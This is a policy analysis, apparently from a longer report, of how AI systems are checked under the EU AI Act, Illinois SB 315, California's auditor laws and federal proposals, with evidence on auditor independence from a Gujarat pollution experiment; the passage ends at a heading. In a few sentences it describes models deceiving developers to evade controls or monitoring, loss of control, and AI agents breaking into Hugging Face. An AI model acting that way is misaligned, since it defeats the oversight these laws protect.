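### A hiring tool, a face recognition system and a medical device

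The program that scores job applications falls under employment in Annex III, so Article 43 requires its developer to use internal control. This is true even if the developer follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has accepted for use under the Act. Following one would give the program a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would treat it as compliant with whatever the standard covers.

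Some providers in the same area can avoid even that if they conclude that their system, though on the Annex III list, poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by date. They must document their reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, such as a program that scores applicants.

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III where a notified body may be compulsory. It includes remote biometric identification, such as face recognition software that a football club buys to pick out banned supporters in a crowd. A developer that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements can choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist, if it has applied only part of them, or if the Commission has accepted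 a standard with restrictions, in which case the body reviews only the restricted part. If standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" to take their place. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, which oversees products already on sale, acts as the notified body.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of software that runs on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission has a notified body do the assessment on its behalf, but the provider still pays for it. The amendments are published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

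The third system is software that marks suspected tumours on X-rays. EU medical device law already requires a notified body to assess such software, which is part of why it is high-risk under the AI Act. A simple device that its manufacturer may certify without a notified body would not be high-risk by this route. The provider follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. The Omnibus added a review of the AI quality management system and the periodic audits from Annex VII, but the provider can build the AI procedures into its existing quality system for medical devices.

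The maker of the X-ray software needs a notified body even if it follows harmonised standards, because medical device law has no exemption for following them. Toy law lets a toymaker skip an outside examination if it follows harmonised standards for all the safety requirements. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the toymaker keeps this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The Omnibus makes clear that adding AI to a product doesn't in itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body.

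### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union now gives these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring tools and biometric systems |
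| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Older systems sold to private customers may never have to comply, because the Act exempts any high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. For example, a developer that sells one copy of its hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without a conformity assessment. Developers usually update their software often, so how many systems stay exempt depends on which updates count as significant.

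The delay happened mainly because the standards weren't ready. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In July 2026, they announced the first standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. EN 18286 passed that check and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

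EN 18286 doesn't yet let the maker of the face recognition software choose internal control, because it covers how the company manages its work. That choice depends on standards for the system itself, covering matters such as data quality and accuracy. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness were still in development when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed them. If they aren't finished by December 2027, and the Commission writes no common specifications, every new biometric system in Annex III will need outside assessment. Once they are finished, providers that follow them will be able to do without a notified body. The bodies writing the standards will therefore help decide how much outside checking takes place, and outsiders have trouble following their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)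 reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies develop the standards.

Notified bodies are scarce too. The certification company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that it was the first organisation authorised to assess biometric systems under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. For medical devices, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

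The Omnibus is meant to ease this shortage. A body can make a single application for designation under the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for it. Bodies already designated under product laws can check AI requirements in the meantime, provided their independence and competence have been assessed. But the preamble gives them this power for eighteen months from July 2026, which would end about six months before the rules for regulated products start. The binding article sets only a deadline for applying. If the article prevails, as binding text normally does over a preamble, bodies with pending applications could keep checking AI requirements.

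### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as the provider sells it. Article 27 addresses how an organisation then uses the system, and requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

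A city council that uses the hiring program must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket that uses it to fill the same kind of job doesn't have to. The private football club and a hospital with the X-ray software are also exempt, unless the hospital also uses the software for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

The assessment has to describe:

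- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

For the council, the fourth item would include the risk that a career break lowers an applicant's score, and the last would include how a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision. If the council has already covered some of this in a data protection impact assessment, the Omnibus lets it refer to the relevant parts or copy them in. The AI Office must produce a questionnaire for deployers, with an automated tool. The council can reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or one done by the provider, and must update the assessment when it becomes outdated.

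The deployer then sends the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, but nobody has to verify it. The authority doesn't have to approve, answer or read the assessment before the deployer switches the system on. No independent reviewer takes part, unlike in Canada, where one does from Level II. The deployer also doesn't have to consult the authority if a high risk remains, although data protection law would require that. Public authorities must put a summary of their findings in an EU database, so outsiders can at least question a council's conclusions, but a bank that scores borrowers has no such duty.

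### General-purpose models

Article 43's conformity assessments don't apply to the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so their providers need no notified body or certificate for the model itself. A hiring program built on one still needs its own conformity assessment. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk" and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do any of the evaluation.

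The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission, goes further. In its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience evaluating models, and adequate information security. The company must give them enough access, information and time. After release, it should also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

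A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call, and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both exceptions seem reasonable, and the first avoids using scarce evaluators to repeat tests on a near-identical model. But the company makes the first judgement about whether each exception applies, so a strict company and a lax one could both report that they had followed the Code.

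The Code also requires internal checks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a company must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The last three correspond roughly to the Three Lines Model, in which internal audit provides assurance. A company that fully implements this part of the Code would therefore create an internal audit function, which most frontier developers' published policies still lacked in 2025.

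Only following harmonised standards gives a company a presumption of conformity; signing the Code of Practice doesn't. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write those standards for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance in another way.

The Commission has the strongest check, because Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do this when the documents it has requested aren't enough to establish compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever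 is higher.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By October, the rules faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as their first test, after incidents at AI labs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a modest start compared with testing a model.

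### Should providers of high-risk systems assess themselves?

The Act limits outside assessment of systems such as those used in hiring and credit "at least in an initial phase". According to its preamble, this is mainly because professional certifiers have long experience of product safety, but these systems pose different risks. An engineer who certifies lifts may be no better than the developer at judging whether a score treats applicants fairly.

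The stronger argument for self-assessment is probably that notified bodies have limited capacity. If every new hiring tool, exam grader and credit scoring system needed a certificate, providers would queue for a handful of notified bodies, and small companies would struggle most with the fees and the wait. The Omnibus already lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. A rushed certificate might also be worse than none, because buyers would trust it more than a provider's self-assessment.

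A provider that assesses itself through internal control must keep a file that an authority can demand years later, and it can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching its duties. This gives companies a reason to do the assessment properly.

The weakness of internal control is that many of the requirements call for judgement, and only the provider exercises it. For example, the developer of the program with an impact ratio of 0.70 for women must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but the Act sets no threshold. The developer could adjust the program, raise the ratio to 0.74, record that further changes would reduce accuracy, and declare conformity. A notified body might accept that reasoning too, but it would at least have to ask for the evidence. Rejected applicants can't see that evidence because the technical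 file isn't public.

When a provider assesses itself, outside checks depend on market surveillance authorities. They can obtain documentation and training data, see source code if other checks prove insufficient, and order the provider to correct or withdraw a system. The AI Office has these powers over systems built on the same company's general-purpose model and over AI in very large platforms, where its checks start with the yearly platform audit. It can also inspect premises and appoint independent auditors. National authorities oversee most other systems, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in designating theirs a week before the August 2025 deadline.

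An authority that waits for complaints is likely to receive very few, as New York's did. Equality bodies may spot discrimination sooner. But under the Omnibus they request a provider's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which adds a step to an investigation unless another law lets them ask the provider directly.

The shortage of assessors is a better reason to start with self-assessment than to keep it. Article 43 lets the Commission extend review by notified bodies to the other areas of Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough bodies are available. Counting the available bodies will be easy, but someone has to examine providers' files to judge how well self-assessment works. National authorities could draw a random sample of self-assessed hiring tools in 2028, pay notified bodies to assess them again, and compare the conclusions.

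## What must audits of frontier AI developers cover in Illinois and California?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The auditor will mainly check whether each company followed its own safety plan. The requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. In September, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The EU's AI Act doesn't require an outsider to evaluate even the most capable models.

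### What the developer decides for itself

The Illinois act applies mostly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act therefore does not cover a hiring program that discriminates against thousands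 of applicants.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
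- its response to safety incidents
- the risks from using its own models internally

The act doesn't set any of the thresholds. The developer also assesses its own models and publishes a summary of the results by the time it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

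### What the auditor may see

Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains all the duties described so far. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. A company can end its arrangement with an embedded evaluator, but it can't lawfully withdraw the auditor's access. However, the right covers only "materials", and the act doesn't expressly let the auditor interview employees, visit offices or run tests on a model. The EU's platform auditors can have access to data, staff, premises and test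 systems. An Illinois auditor could argue that proper auditing standards call for interviews. If the company still refused, the state's Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit without interviews doesn't meet the act's requirements, because the list of violations doesn't mention refusing access.

The developer may also impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes and copying or removing anything. These limits make sense for material that would help someone steal a model. But auditors keep working papers so that another professional can retrace how they reached a conclusion, and a strict ban on notes would make that very difficult.

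### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to implement them and given them enough power
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
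- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The description of methods should let readers tell a thorough audit from a quick one. But the act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material", or specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both meet the requirements.

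The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It decides what to redact, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

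The agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted version, and they can request access only to a copy "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. In an ordinary year, the next auditor is the person most likely to check the redactions. The auditor sees the full documents and must check compliance with Section 10, which includes the redaction rules.

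### What happens after a bad report

A developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, though an unfavourable audit report is not in itself a violation. An auditor who documents noncompliance has therefore done much of the work the Attorney General would need to do to prove a violation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

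The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and members of the public have no right to sue under the act. Because $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the fine. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

### Which duties the audit leaves out

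The Illinois act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's guide describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the act.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Section | Must the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | 10(a) | Yes |
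| Publish material changes to the framework, with a justification | 10(b) | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new model | 10(c) | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 10(f) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 | No |
| File a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee | 18 | No |
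| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | 20 | No |

The most serious gap is that the audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The auditor must check whether the developer followed its framework in handling the incident, but not whether it reported the incident to the state. A developer could receive a favourable report in a year when it concealed an incident.

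The developer also makes the first judgement about which incidents count. Under the act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would qualify. The 22 July text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), counts stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is injured.

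The gap in Illinois may be a drafting oversight, because the state would expect a federal audit to cover something its own audit leaves out. Section 17 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An auditor might reasonably examine the anonymous reporting channel as one of the company's internal controls, since managers can learn through it that staff are ignoring the framework. But the auditor doesn't have to find out whether the company punished anyone who used it.

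A developer can make some of these duties subject to audit by including them in its own framework. If it commits there to reporting every incident within 72 hours, the auditor has to check that commitment too.

### Can the auditor judge whether the thresholds are adequate?

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Untrained volunteers use the model to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the volunteers complete at least 50% of the steps. They complete 40%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

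The auditor can check that the volunteers were untrained, that the 40% figure is correct and that the right people reviewed it. If so, the developer has complied, even if the auditor thinks 30% would already be dangerous. A more cautious developer might set its threshold at 30%, get the same 40% result and also release its model without the safeguards. The auditor would have to report a deviation, so the more cautious developer would get the worse report even though both models gave the volunteers the same help.

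A developer could also raise its threshold after seeing the result. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which could be after the model's release. The auditor would check that the developer published the justification on time, but the act doesn't require the justification to be convincing.

Developers can avoid the problem by promising very little. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several companies' existing frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check because the company complies whether or not it asks an expert.

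The auditor still has some room to criticise a threshold. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if the developer claims to follow a standard that contains thresholds, the auditor can compare them with the developer's own. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could also find that only the team that wanted to release the model had reviewed the threshold.

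Section 10's ban on false statements probably gives the auditor the most room to question a developer's tests. If the developer announced that its model poses no serious biological risk, and the auditor found that the laboratory task was too different from weapons work to support that claim, the announcement could be materially misleading. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would have to consider whether the evidence made the claim reasonable. That is close to judging the test itself, and resembles METR's finding that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. An accounting firm may be reluctant to make that judgment when the act requires it only to assess compliance.

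The NYU center calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason, and defends the choice because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. Akerman, a law firm, compares the act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. This limit is defensible because an auditor who set the threshold for acceptable risk would be making policy, as would one who invented a threshold for an EU platform. But under the act, only the developer decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

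### How Illinois differs from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act already make large developers publish frameworks and report incidents. Levi and colleagues compare the three laws:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
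|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same, with more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 people | Same | 100 people |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None |

Both of the earlier laws nearly included an audit requirement. According to the NYU center, New York passed a similar requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. The committee's analysis also lists three other California bills, on healthcare AI and companion chatbots, that had audit requirements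 in earlier versions.

In a letter opposing another bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle to AI auditing was the lack of rules on who may audit, which standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable. California has therefore started with rules for auditors, whereas Illinois started by requiring developers to hire them.

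### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, creates "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

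No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The main incentive is legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the harm.

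It is unclear which standards will qualify. The version of the bill the committee analysed in July would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final law creates no commission and focuses on auditors' qualifications. The working groups will help identify standards, but the law doesn't explicitly require the agency to publish a set for auditors to use.

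The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition would apparently include an outside audit of the controls that keep a hiring program within California's discrimination law, because it isn't limited to frontier models.

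To register, auditors submit their procedures, the standards they apply and any certifications they hold. There is no examination, and the state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for cases where none exist. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules are exempt from some of the requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

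California's AB 1405 requires the audit report to state what the auditor didn't examine and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is an improvement on Illinois, where the auditor only has to describe the information it reviewed. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

An auditor who works in both states could face conflicting demands. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid copying and note-taking. It is uncertain whether an Illinois audit of a California company counts as a covered audit under AB 1405. It might count because the controls it examines would largely be those that SB 53 requires, but a clause in AB 1405 protects audits that other statutes already require and may exempt it.

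### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee the auditors, which the draft also calls independent verification organisations. Unlike in California, large developers would have to hire an auditor. Also in June, Anthropic published its own framework for legislation, which the California committee's analysis quotes at length.

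| | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Twice a year | Regularly |
| Main question | Did the developer comply, and do its controls work? | Did it comply, and are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? | Is its own report on its risks sound? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Unredacted risk report, most capable models and answers to questions |
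| Who qualifies | Anyone with demonstrated competence | Organisations with a federal licence | Qualified evaluators, with a licensing system to be explored |

Both the federal proposal and Anthropic's framework would have an outsider judge whether the developer's approach is adequate, which Illinois mostly avoids. In the biological test example, a federal auditor could report that the 50% threshold was too high. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate.

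The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was less demanding in some respects. Politico published the draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

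The Great American AI Act could also restrict the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it includes a three-year preemption clause. If Congress adopted such a clause and it covered audits, a federal audit could replace the Illinois one before Illinois learned much from its own.

### Does Illinois require auditors who don't exist?

The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) made the most detailed case against the Illinois audit in testimony to state legislators. It argued that nobody had developed recognised standards, certification or methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It said developers would have to find auditors who didn't exist for "undefined audits against non-existent standards", or face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement, or delay it until a study found that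 the necessary expertise existed. Some of its other complaints, about "unreasonable" risk and child safety, concern wording that isn't in the final act.

People who support mandatory audits accept much of this description. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that work on AI assurance was fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, an opinion piece republished by The Korea Times (2026), notes that the act requires no licence and creates no board to discipline bad auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote the piece, founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the new demand. They think accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its stated controls but still have to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models instead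 of certifying compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would audit.

The NYU center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop standards and expertise. It adds that the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its published framework, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

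This second argument answers a good part of the objection. Accountants already have general standards for checking whether a company did what it claims, and California's AB 1405 accepts reports that follow the American accounting profession's attestation standards. An auditor doesn't need a new science to find out whether a company ran its promised tests before a release. The audit is feasible partly because it leaves out the hardest question, which is how good the tests themselves are. NetChoice's objection is stronger on that question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

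The argument that the law will create its own profession is less certain. The Malackowskis compare AI with electricity. In 1894, when faulty products were burning down buildings, an insurance investigator began testing electricity in a Chicago laboratory that became the safety certifier Underwriters Laboratories. In their account, people first learn to measure a technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. Illinois, however, has required the audits before anyone has agreed on what to measure. Even in New York City, which did define a measurement, auditors disagreed about what the law required of them.

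The Illinois emergency management agency could reduce this risk by publishing non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as the NYU center suggests. The act doesn't explicitly give the agency power to set binding audit standards, but from 2029 the agency must report every year to the legislature and can recommend changes to the law.

Virginia may license auditors before Illinois receives its first reports. Virginia's HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study auditor licensing and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that supported the California laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

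## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

In Illinois, a frontier developer will choose and pay the auditor that judges whether it followed its own safety framework, and will decide whether to rehire that auditor the next year. New York's employers and the EU's large platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Even an honest auditor in this position has reasons to be lenient with the client.

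Competition is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, because an auditor can win business by being lenient if companies can avoid strict auditors. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that failed their car. Among the EU's platforms, X replaced its auditor, FTI, the year after FTI's critical audit, though the timing doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient firm.

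An auditor that sells other services has more to lose if a client leaves. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both audits and consulting, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to the accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Emissions testing stations that had more services to sell their customers were also more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard. But one study found that the chance to sell other services didn't affect the quality of the expert reports that accountants write for takeover targets. In New York, some auditors of hiring tools also sell advice on fixing them.

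Auditors may also become more lenient with a company over time. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors went easier on businesses they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly would help, but a new auditor at a large platform might take a long time just to understand its advertising data.

Besides paying their auditors, AI companies control auditors' access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them this access. That pressure would exist even if the company did not pay them. A client can also influence the questions auditors ask. Pymetrics, for example, helped frame the questions for its own audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit".

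### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

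In 1996, Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certification for filing false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

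The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. These "back-checks" measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
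4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems:

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
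| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. If the back-checks were right, at least 52 of every 93 reports of compliance were wrong. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

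Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution when someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. Because the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that supported the work, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The reduction in air pollution alone wasn't statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few plants with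 extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowered the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Lenient auditors would still get more customers under back-checks if auditors weren't assigned at random. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random throughout the state, according to J-PAL.

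### How much of this applies to AI

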